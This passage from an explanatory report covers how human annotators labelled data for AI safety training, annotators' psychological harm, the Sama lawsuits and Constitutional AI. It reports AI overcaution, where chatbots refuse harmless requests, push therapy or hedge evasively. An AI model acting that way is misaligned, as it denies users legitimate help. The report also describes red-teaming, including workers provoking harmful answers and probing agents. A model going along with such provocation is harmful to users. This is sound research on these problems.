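Solaiman and Dennison also trained a control model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Its toxicity scores fell between those of the other two models, so good prose alone does not explain the improvement. Memorisation alone does not explain it either, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 training examples.

The ratings are less reassuring than they seem, however, because a well-rated answer can still contain a harmful sentence. Solaiman and Dennison printed a typical answer for several topics, choosing ones rated close to the average. In the example on abuse, which scored nearly 4 out of 5, a child describes what a teacher is doing. The retrained model correctly called it grooming and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

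### InstructGPT and the screening test

Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Some of the customer prompts were sensitive, so candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise upsetting text, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with OpenAI's own labels.
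- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

When hiring labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for written answers. It also asked applicants which cultural groups they could recognise offence against, because it could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that could together recognise offence against many groups. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

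The contractors wrote answers for a first round of training on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking saves labour because ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Those prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. To save money, usually only one contractor labelled each comparison, whereas every Wikipedia comment in *Ex Machina* had at least ten votes.

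Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate.

InstructGPT achieved much less as a safety project. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had learned to follow instructions.

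During training, the labelling instructions required contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions reversed this order only for the final evaluation. Contractors had been screened for their ability to recognise sensitive content, but during training they had to give it less weight than helpfulness. Such content was also uncommon, making up about 7% of the reward model's training prompts.

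It is hard to tell whether the screening improved the labels. The second group of contractors, who came from the same vendors but took no test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. But these figures cover all prompts, and the test was meant to help with the few sensitive ones.

OpenAI at first had contractors mark on the labelling form whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. Röttger and colleagues measured the same problem with broad definitions in their hate speech experiment.

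### Anthropic leaves it to the workers

Bai and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define good behaviour.

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, which accounted for about 80% of the data, and Upwork. Anthropic identified its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people who had together produced about 80% of the data, and judged them by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. It did not check their choices between answers, reasoning that people who write well probably judge well too.

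Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the helpfulness comparisons, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke harmful answers, a task called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two.

The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They also often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although they had been instructed that lying is not helpful. They were not expected to check facts, and links make an answer look better.

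Yet the reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Individual mistakes partly cancel out across many thousands of comparisons, as they did when Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier outperformed single annotators. Mistakes that most workers share, such as a preference for links, do not cancel out. The chatbot trained on both kinds of data was also much harder to provoke than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

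Anthropic released a larger red-teaming collection later that year, with about 39,000 attempts to make its models misbehave. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some Mechanical Turk workers reused one template and changed a word or two each time. This made sense because they earned more by finishing more tasks, but it means the data is less varied than the number of attempts suggests.

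Annotators tagged about 3% of the attempts by type of harm. The most common types were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. The red-teamers chose their own targets and, like random sampling of OpenAI's traffic, produced little data on some of the most serious harms.

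### One rule at a time

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried to fix both the vagueness and the uneven coverage. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Each annotator received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several answers, as in the other projects.

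The annotators were native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree, recruited through a crowd platform that DeepMind did not name. They first worked through 5 to 10 examples with explanations of the right answer. DeepMind used ratings only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks.

The probing task produced 14,576 conversations. A reward model then learned to read a conversation and the text of one rule, and to answer yes or no to whether the chatbot had broken the rule. This was an early form of the classifiers that read a policy and later took over some of the labelling. Sparrow's training combined the average rule score with the general preference score.

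Separate rules had a practical benefit, because DeepMind could see exactly what its data covered. The ratings were far from evenly spread:

| Rules about | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human (four rules) | 11,904 | 43% |
| Hate and harassment (five rules) | 2,449 | 9% |
| Everything else (14 rules) | 13,169 | 48% |

DeepMind had deliberately capped the most unpleasant categories to protect the annotators.

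When people tried to make the finished Sparrow chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Training on general preference alone made Sparrow more popular with annotators but also more likely to break rules, which is good evidence that asking people which answer they prefer is not enough to enforce a policy.

Sparrow did not improve on five of the rules: stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that these rules had too little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the medical rule had 1,168 ratings, while the rule against threats had 517 and is not among the five. Their other suggestions seem more convincing. Sparrow's web searches often found pages that supported giving medical advice. Many of the people who chose the best answer had never done the rule task, so they may have rewarded answers that broke rules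 they had never seen.

Even with education requirements and tutorials, annotators disagreed a good deal about which answer was best. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, almost the same as for the Wikipedia votes on personal attacks.

### Llama 2 and the winning answer that is still unsafe

Meta worked on a much larger scale for Llama 2, an openly released model from 2023, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. For safety prompts, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of these pairs, both answers were unsafe, so a preference alone would not have shown that the chosen answer broke the rules.

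Meta also trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, so that an answer's helpfulness could not simply outweigh its danger. Its researchers noted that data from different vendors led to markedly different results, but did not name the vendors.

### Which vendor supplied what

| Project | Source of the labour | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| PALMS | One hired writer; Surge AI for evaluation | 80 answers |
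| InstructGPT | Upwork and Scale AI | Answers to 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 162,000 comparisons |
| Sparrow | Unnamed crowd platform | 14,576 probing conversations, about 50,000 choices between answers |
| Llama 2 | Unnamed vendors | 1.4 million comparisons |

In PALMS, Surge AI's evaluators measured the change in behaviour but wrote none of the training answers. Scale AI did contribute to InstructGPT's training data, though Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 contractors it supplied. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for both projects and answered the InstructGPT contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

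### When the vendor writes the rules

Vendors also have their own rulebooks. In July 2025 the magazine Inc. reported that Surge AI had left its internal safety guidelines publicly accessible. The document, last updated in July 2024, set out what chatbots could and could not say about medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, among other subjects. According to Futurism's summary of the report, the contractors who had to apply the guidelines worked through a Surge subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and trained commercial models such as Claude.

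Surge took the guidelines offline after Inc. asked about them. A spokesperson said that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The first claim is hard to reconcile with an update only a year earlier, unless the update made only small changes to an old text. The second claim may be true. Surge's contractors worked on Claude, but they may not have used these guidelines, since Anthropic or any other client could have supplied its own.

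A second leak is better evidence that a vendor's rules can affect a client's model. infoDOCKET's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* (2025) quotes a Business Insider report on a Surge spreadsheet for workers who were fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites the workers could use, including Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine, and others they had to avoid, including the New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without Anthropic's knowledge.

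If so, Surge decided which publications could inform a client's training data without the client noticing. A list of websites is much less sensitive than a definition of hate speech, but the client normally writes such rules, and this exception became public only because Business Insider obtained the spreadsheet.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and gives examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI said it would use the document to guide the people who label data. Outsiders can read it, compare versions and object to particular rules, whereas they could read Surge's guidelines only briefly, after they leaked. But publishing a policy does not prove that annotators follow it, and the detailed instructions that vendors receive mostly remain private.

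The first version of the Model Spec also barred models from refusing to translate, summarise or analyse text that the user had supplied, even if the text was offensive. Someone who has received a threatening letter in a foreign language, for example, needs to know what it says. The permitted grades in OpenAI's moderation taxonomy similarly allow quoted hate speech.

### Needless refusal

Refusing harmless requests became the best-known fault of models trained on this kind of data. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model trained to refuse some instructions might also refuse harmless ones. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem with early versions of their chatbot, which gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

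They traced much of this to the red-teaming task. Workers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, and the reward model learned to score the other one higher. Suppose a user asks for help with a robbery, and the model offers a plan in one answer and "I can't answer that" in the other. The worker picks the plan, so the refusal gets the higher reward, which is the right result for this prompt. But the conversation then continues from the harmful answer, and the workers never had to look for the best possible reply, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of it. The data therefore contained very few examples of replies better than a refusal.

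Refusal is also easier to learn than helpfulness. A model only has to recognise that a request looks harmful and produce one stock sentence, which works for nearly every red-teaming prompt. Bai and colleagues found that their chatbot's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

As an immediate remedy, the researchers used a larger share of ordinary, helpful prompts in the last stage of training, which partly solved the problem. For later data collection, they planned to ask workers to choose the best answer instead of the worst. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harm found it confusing to reward the least harmful reply, and made mistakes. Clearer instructions would have to tell workers to try to provoke harm when writing the prompt but to judge the answers fairly.

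Other developers wrote the limits of refusal into their rules. Sparrow's rule on money forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment, so an annotator can mark an explanation of bonds as following the rule. Without the exception, a cautious annotator might mark it as a breach, and the model would learn to avoid the whole subject. Under Meta's guidelines for Llama 2, a good answer to a risky prompt first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks, and finally gives more information if possible.

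The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation contained the most explicit trade-off. Annotators normally had to put harmlessness and truthfulness ahead of helpfulness. But they were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less harmless or truthful, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

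These rules are sensible, but the evidence that they reduce refusals is weak. The trade-off rule came too late to affect InstructGPT's training, and none of these projects trained one model on the old instructions and another on the new ones to compare how often each refused. The only remedy that Bai and colleagues reported as at least partly effective was changing the mix of prompts, without changing the instructions.

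There is better reason to think that instructions can cause such faults. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and InstructGPT gave evasive answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible. Each hedged answer may have looked reasonable to the contractor who rewarded it, and the fault became obvious only when the model hedged routinely.

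### What safety annotators do now

Annotators still compare pairs of answers, but they increasingly write down the reasons for their choices. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of the company for investors, describes annotators who explain why one answer is better and subject experts who write rubrics, which are scorecards for judging answers. A rubric for a medical question might give points for asking about other medicines and deduct points for naming a dose. A choice between two answers covers only those two, but once an expert has written a rubric, a model can apply it to thousands of answers.

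The profile also describes red-teaming of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or sending messages. Annotators try to get an agent to break its safety and security rules, then suggest how to fix the weakness. This requires a different kind of judgement, because an agent's actions can do damage even when everything it writes is harmless. Investor profiles tend to repeat what a company says about itself, so this one is better evidence of what Surge sells than of what most of its workers do.

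Other annotators read real conversations. In 2025, contract workers who reviewed chats to improve Meta's AI said that users often shared personal information, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Real chats are useful because they contain ordinary requests that a model should not refuse, in the words people actually use, which red-teamers paid to provoke harm rarely write. But reviewing these chats lets strangers see users' personal information. OpenAI had faced the same problem with InstructGPT, and filtered its training prompts for personal information after telling users of its test interface that it might train on what they typed.

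## What the work does to annotators, and what protects them

Most of the medical evidence on this kind of work concerns content moderators. Annotators often read similar material, but the evidence about them comes mainly from small studies and their own accounts.

### The Nairobi diagnoses

About 185 people who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi are suing Sama and Meta. On December 4, 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had diagnosed more than 140 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, as Stockwell reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). The PTSD was severe or extremely severe in 81% of the people assessed, according to Odongo's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026), and at least 40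 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence than an interview with a journalist, but these examinations were part of a claim for damages, and no trial has tested them yet. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya examined 140 moderators, so nearly all of them seem to have received a diagnosis. Either the harm was close to universal, or the moderators who felt worst were the ones who came forward.

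Even in the second case, severe illness was common. If the diagnoses are sound, 81% of 140 is about 113 people, or 61% of the 185 claimants even if the other 45 were well. Just over 200 people lost their jobs when Sama closed its moderation operation in 2023. If the claimants all came from that group, roughly half of it had severe PTSD.

It is harder to say how much of the illness the work caused. The press reports mention no assessments from before the moderators started, and no comparison with similar people in other jobs. When Kanyanya saw the moderators, they had been out of the job for about a year, and many of the migrants had lost their work permits. Unemployment and an uncertain right to stay could also have caused depression. But the moderators reported flashbacks and nightmares about particular posts, which unemployment does not explain, and Kanyanya named moderation as the main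 cause.

The figures do not apply directly to annotators. Moderators watched videos as well as reading text, and had 70 seconds for each item, later cut to 50. Sama's annotators on the OpenAI project read only text, apart from the image pilot, and had at least two minutes for each passage. Moderators also reviewed posts from their own part of the world. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator, under the name Wabe, who began seeing friends' faces within weeks of starting. Annotators who read text from a language model don't face that, but a larger share of what they read may be harmful, because clients select the items.

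### What annotators report

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, studied moderators, labellers and red-teamers together. They surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, and later tried out their recommendations in workshops with 14. Participants described tools and performance measures that did not suit the work, inadequate workplace support and few chances to advance.

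Of the 67 people surveyed, 36 did some labelling, but only 11 did labelling alone and only four did red-teaming alone. These last two groups are too small to show how common a problem is. If four of the 11 people who only labelled had reported a symptom, the true share among such workers could plausibly be from 11% to 69%.

The researchers recruited participants through contacts at technology companies and vendors, who passed the invitation on. This method probably missed people who had quit because of the work. Nearly 78% of those surveyed were full-time employees, so the study provides little information about freelancers who label from home. The researchers also did not ask for employers' names, which made it safer to answer but makes it impossible to compare companies.

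Six freelance contractors filed *Schuster v. Scale AI* in federal court in California on January 17, 2025. Unlike the Kenyan case, this one concerns annotators. The contractors worked on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training AI models, and say that reviewing and engaging with disturbing content caused them severe psychological harm, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. The law-firm blog Workforce Bulletin lists depression, anxiety, PTSD and "moral injury" among the claims. These are allegations by people who chose to sue, and they cannot show how many other contractors had the same experience.

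Moral injury is the distress of acting against one's own values. It may be a bigger risk for some annotators than for moderators, because a red-teamer may have to write the kind of threat that a moderator would remove. Zhang and colleagues compare red-teamers with actors and military interrogators, who also have to adopt roles that conflict with their values. The comparison is reasonable, but it comes from research on other professions and doesn't measure moral injury in red-teamers.

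Reports by unions and campaign groups include more accounts from annotators. US data workers, for example, described time pressure and poor training to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Such groups are likely to hear from people with complaints, so their reports are useful for learning what can go wrong and for details that employers leave out, but not for estimating what share of annotators become ill.

### Greyscale, blurring and Tetris

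Researchers have most directly tested protective measures that change how an image looks. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) showed reviewers greyscale and blurred images during real moderation work, and measured their mood, speed and accuracy before and after. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact. Reviewers, who had to identify what was in the images, found full blurring difficult to work with.

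Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* by letting people uncover only as much of a blurred image as they needed. In experiments with crowd workers, this reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies suggest that such protections interfere little with the work, but an improvement in mood during a task does not show that they would prevent PTSD after two years in the job.

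Another idea is to interfere with the formation of disturbing memories. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Holmes, James and colleagues showed 40 volunteers a distressing film. Thirty minutes later, half of them played the computer game Tetris for ten minutes, and they had fewer flashbacks over the following week than the others. Zhang and colleagues list the game among the measures researchers have explored for content workers. Using it at work would be awkward, however, because the volunteers saw one short film, while a moderator working at 50 seconds an item gets through 576 items in eight hours.

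The display measures do little for text. Greyscale does not change a written description, and an annotator must read a passage to label it. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier work on such tools dealt mainly with images and video. The annotators who sorted text for OpenAI's classifier therefore depended for protection almost entirely on how Sama organised their work.

### Limits, rotation and the right to refuse

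An employer can limit the hours a person spends on harmful material, or mix harmless items into the queue. Mixing in harmless items is simple but expensive. Active learning, which selects the messages to be labelled, raised the share of undesired messages in OpenAI's data to about 40%. Adding one unselected message for every selected one would lower that to about 22%, but it would double the number of labels to pay for. DeepMind limited exposure by collecting fewer ratings in the most unpleasant categories, which left it with less data on hate and harassment.

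Rotating people between harmful and milder projects requires a vendor to have enough mild work and to train more people on each set of instructions. It also leaves total exposure unchanged. Having ten people each read harmful text for one month, instead of one person for ten months, reduces total harm only if harm grows faster than exposure. That is plausible for PTSD, but the studies here have not tested it.

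A right to refuse work protects annotators only if they aren't penalized for using it. OpenAI understood that Sama's annotators could decline any work without penalty, but the annotators earned a monthly bonus for handling explicit material. If declining that material meant losing the bonus, refusal did carry a penalty. To remove this financial pressure to stay, an employer would have to keep paying the bonus for some time after an annotator moves to other work.

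Counselling is the protection that companies mention most. Sama said it offered "unlimited mental health support" (Associated Press, 2026). Odongo, drawing on court papers, reports that Sama provided little professional counselling and that confidentiality agreements kept some moderators from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

The amount of support on paper is a poor measure of protection. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, assessed Sama in 2023 and again in 2025. It counted 22 changes or new commitments, including revised overtime and leave policies, but gave the company 3 out of 10 because it awards points only for what it can confirm. Sama got one point each for pay, conditions and contracts, and none for management or worker representation.

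### How a target cancels a protection

Productivity targets can defeat most of these measures without anyone breaking a rule. At 50 seconds an item, a moderator who attends a half-hour counselling session misses 36 items. If the daily target stays the same, the moderator has to average 47 seconds an item for the rest of the shift. People will then skip sessions that the employer can truthfully say were available.

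Tools with no noticeable drawback in an experiment can also become a burden in a job with tighter time limits. If uncovering a blurred image takes an extra five seconds, that is 10% of a 50-second allowance but only about 1% of the 7.7 minutes that Sama's own figures imply for each OpenAI passage.

According to Odongo, Sama monitored moderators' activity to the minute, using measures such as average handling time. Supervisors sometimes asked people applying for sick leave to come to the office. Cutting the time allowed per item from 70 to 50 seconds raised the number of items in an eight-hour day from 411 to 576. Each moderator therefore saw 40% more material in the same hours, an increase that a limit on hours of exposure would not have detected.

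Annotators get a real break only if the employer lowers their target to allow for it, and someone has to bear the cost of the items they don't label in that time. Clients who buy labels by the hour, as OpenAI did from Sama, already pay for the break. When clients pay per item, the vendor or the annotator bears the cost unless the price goes up.

Giving more of the labelling to models would reduce exposure further than any of these measures, though it does so by removing the job.

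### Who answers for a contractor's workers in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. Sama had dismissed him in 2019 after he led an attempt to form a union. Sama says he bullied and coerced colleagues, but in his dismissal letter it also accused him of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk, as Vota recounts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026).

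Meta tried to be removed from the case before any court considered the working conditions, arguing that it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. If courts accept this argument, a company can set the rules and pace of work abroad and leave any liability with a contractor that has much less money.

Kenyan courts have so far rejected Meta's challenge to their jurisdiction, in rulings that Nothias sets out in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case brought by Motaung, a former Facebook moderator. Motaung's lawyers had argued that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. Gakeri said it would be "inopportune" to strike out the petition, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). His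 ruling did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

The larger group sued in March 2023, after Sama closed the moderation operation. They said their dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they had worked in Facebook's own software. By that reasoning, a client's labelling tool could also help make the client the employer of a vendor's annotators, although no Kenyan court seems to have considered that.

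In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ordered medical and psychological care for the moderators. Mediation began in August and failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead against Meta. It also set aside Ongaya's orders on working conditions because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The orders set aside appear to include the one for medical and psychological care.

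Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. The economists who studied its job programme put pay at its delivery centre at about $301 a month, or 2.5 times the formal minimum. The two figures may refer to different jobs or years. Even a high wage would be a weak answer to a claim of psychological injury.

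Reports of the sum at stake differ widely. The Associated Press gives $1.6 billion, while The Citizen gives 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings (about $200 million), which is exactly 140 million shillings for each of 185 people. The Citizen's figure is much more likely to be right. Nothias links the number 1.6 billion to a different suit, in which Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of spreading incitement during Ethiopia's civil war, and news reports may have confused the two cases.

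There also seems to be a newer claim, for 3.6 billion shillings. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a suit by 30 people, while Odongo attributes the same total to almost 190 moderators. The smaller number fits better, because 190 claimants would be asking for about 19 million shillings each, far below what the larger group had already demanded, while 30 would be asking for 120 million each.

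### Scale AI's settlement

In a different kind of case, Scale AI's contractors in California claimed that Scale had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. Employees in California have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay that independent contractors generally lack. Scale disputed the claims, then agreed to a $12.5 million settlement after mediation. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

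The $12.5 million fund covers people who worked for Scale and two related channels while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. It settles wage claims and does not compensate workers for trauma. The psychological claims in *Schuster* are separate. The fund does not cover contractors in Nairobi or Manila.

Whether annotators are classified as employees or contractors still affects their health indirectly, since employees generally have access to workers' compensation for injuries and most contractors do not. Contractors may also be closely supervised. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's monitoring of workers' screens and its identity checks, as Popular AI reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Scale rejected the allegations, saying it discloses these practices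 and contributors agree to them.

### The end of Sama

On April 16, 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending a major contract. Most of them worked on that contract. The work included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, and it promised to support those affected, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told reporters that client programmes evolve and that this was standard in the industry.

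Seven months later, on November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

Lawsuits may have contributed to Sama's liquidation, but so may the recent loss of the client that supported much of its Nairobi workforce. Some people will see the liquidation as liability law working as intended, because Sama's prices had not covered the illness its work caused, and the business was no longer profitable once injured workers could sue. The company's own letter supports this account by citing the lawsuits, though a firm in liquidation has reasons to blame its opponents. HapaKenya (2026) suspected that legal and regulatory pressure also lay behind Meta's decision, but its only evidence was the timing, which the leak about the smart glasses explains at least as well.

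There is another reason to doubt that liability corrected anything. Sama had stopped moderating Facebook in 2023, and Meta moved that work to Majorel. Most of the people who lost their jobs in 2026 were annotators on another project, and the moderators with PTSD had still not received damages.

The other way to see it is that more than a thousand people lost good jobs. The evidence that the jobs were good is unusually strong, because the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar had run a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who applied for Sama's training. Vota reports that training combined with a referral to a job at Sama raised monthly earnings by 37%, and by 60% among women, and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. Training without the referral produced no gain after two and a half years, so the benefit came from access to the job.

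The trial took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract, so it cannot show what happens when 1,108 people with similar skills look for work in the same month. Former Sama workers in the study reported higher earnings after leaving, but they left one at a time and were not a random selection. The results Vota reports are also financial, so they do not rule out psychological harm to some of the same people.

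Both accounts can be true, because the harms and the benefits fell largely on different people. A few hundred moderators and annotators handled the worst material, while a much larger staff earned better wages labelling streets and household scenes. For the 1,108, the loss of income is much better documented than any gain in safety. Vota concludes that the development funders who backed Sama never allowed for the risk of one client leaving. That seems right, and a better counselling programme would not have fixed that problem.

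The liquidation also makes the rulings on Meta more important, because without them the moderators might have had no solvent defendant. The moderators have asked the court to hold all the defendants jointly and severally liable, so each would owe the full amount. If they win and Sama has nothing left, Meta would have to pay Sama's share. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African technology watchdog, called for compensation and for tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

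### Unions and buyers' guidelines

Workers have also tried to improve conditions without going to court. In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a moderators' union in Nairobi, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In January 2025, annotators in Kenya launched the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for fair pay, proper contracts and mental health support.

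A separate association makes sense because many annotators work from home through an online platform, under names that hide the client, and have no colleagues to share experiences with. An association can collect their experiences and speak publicly when a single annotator would risk losing the account. It has less power over the work itself, because a platform can send tasks to another country far more easily than a company can move a factory. Even office workers may lose their jobs for organising, as Motaung's dismissal shows.

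Clients are in a stronger position to change conditions, since they decide what to buy and what to pay. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that commission labelling. They ask the buyer to:

- pay all workers above the local living wage, under a suitable payment model;
- run a pilot before the full project;
- choose suitable workers for the task;
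- provide instructions that someone has checked;
- set up clear and regular ways for workers to communicate with the project team.

Several of these would have helped on the OpenAI project. The annotator who asked whether a story counted as sexual violence needed a reliable way to get an answer. A pilot measures how long each item takes, so the buyer can set a humane pace before signing a contract. But Sama's image project was a pilot, and it still went wrong, because the two companies had not settled which images to exclude.

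The Partnership on AI's guidelines are voluntary, and a buyer can adopt them without letting anyone check that it follows them. They are also more specific about pay and instructions than about psychological injury. To prevent such injury, a buyer would need to add contract terms such as a maximum number of hours on harmful material, lower targets for people who take breaks or attend counselling, and care that continues after the project ends. Continued care matters most when the vendor may go out of business, and the client would have to set aside the money for it in advance. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership when it hired Sama, and the Partnership had already published a paper on responsible sourcing in 2021.

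## Replacing vendor labels with written policies and model judgements

Many measures that protect annotators make each label slower or more expensive to produce. Developers had their own reasons to want fewer human labels, and from 2022 they began using language models for much of the judging.

### Why developers wanted fewer labels

Models are far cheaper than human labellers. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI paid Sama between 45 cents and $1.61 to label a passage. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and had them label 4,000 of its posts. With the full policy of about 3,000 words, the most expensive model cost $63, or 1.6 cents a post. Sama's passages were often longer than a post, but longer text would add little to this price because most of what the model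 reads is the policy.

Human labels also make rules slow to change, because the old classifier keeps enforcing the old rule until it has been retrained on new labels. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on moderating video, images and text, says that collecting data, labelling it and retraining usually takes weeks.

Annotators can also introduce preferences that nobody requested. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means paying to have the data labelled again.

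Cost, speed and control are the main arguments in the OpenAI and Anthropic papers, which say little about harm to annotators. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), however, counts less exposure to graphic material among the benefits of its policy-reading classifier.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. One is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

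In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time against a randomly chosen principle. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model gave two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model chose between them according to one of the principles. The researchers kept the probability it gave each answer as a soft label, so a close decision might enter the data as 60 to 40, like the split votes in *Ex Machina*. They combined the 182,831 machine-made comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up 43% of the total, then trained a reward model and a chatbot in the usual way.

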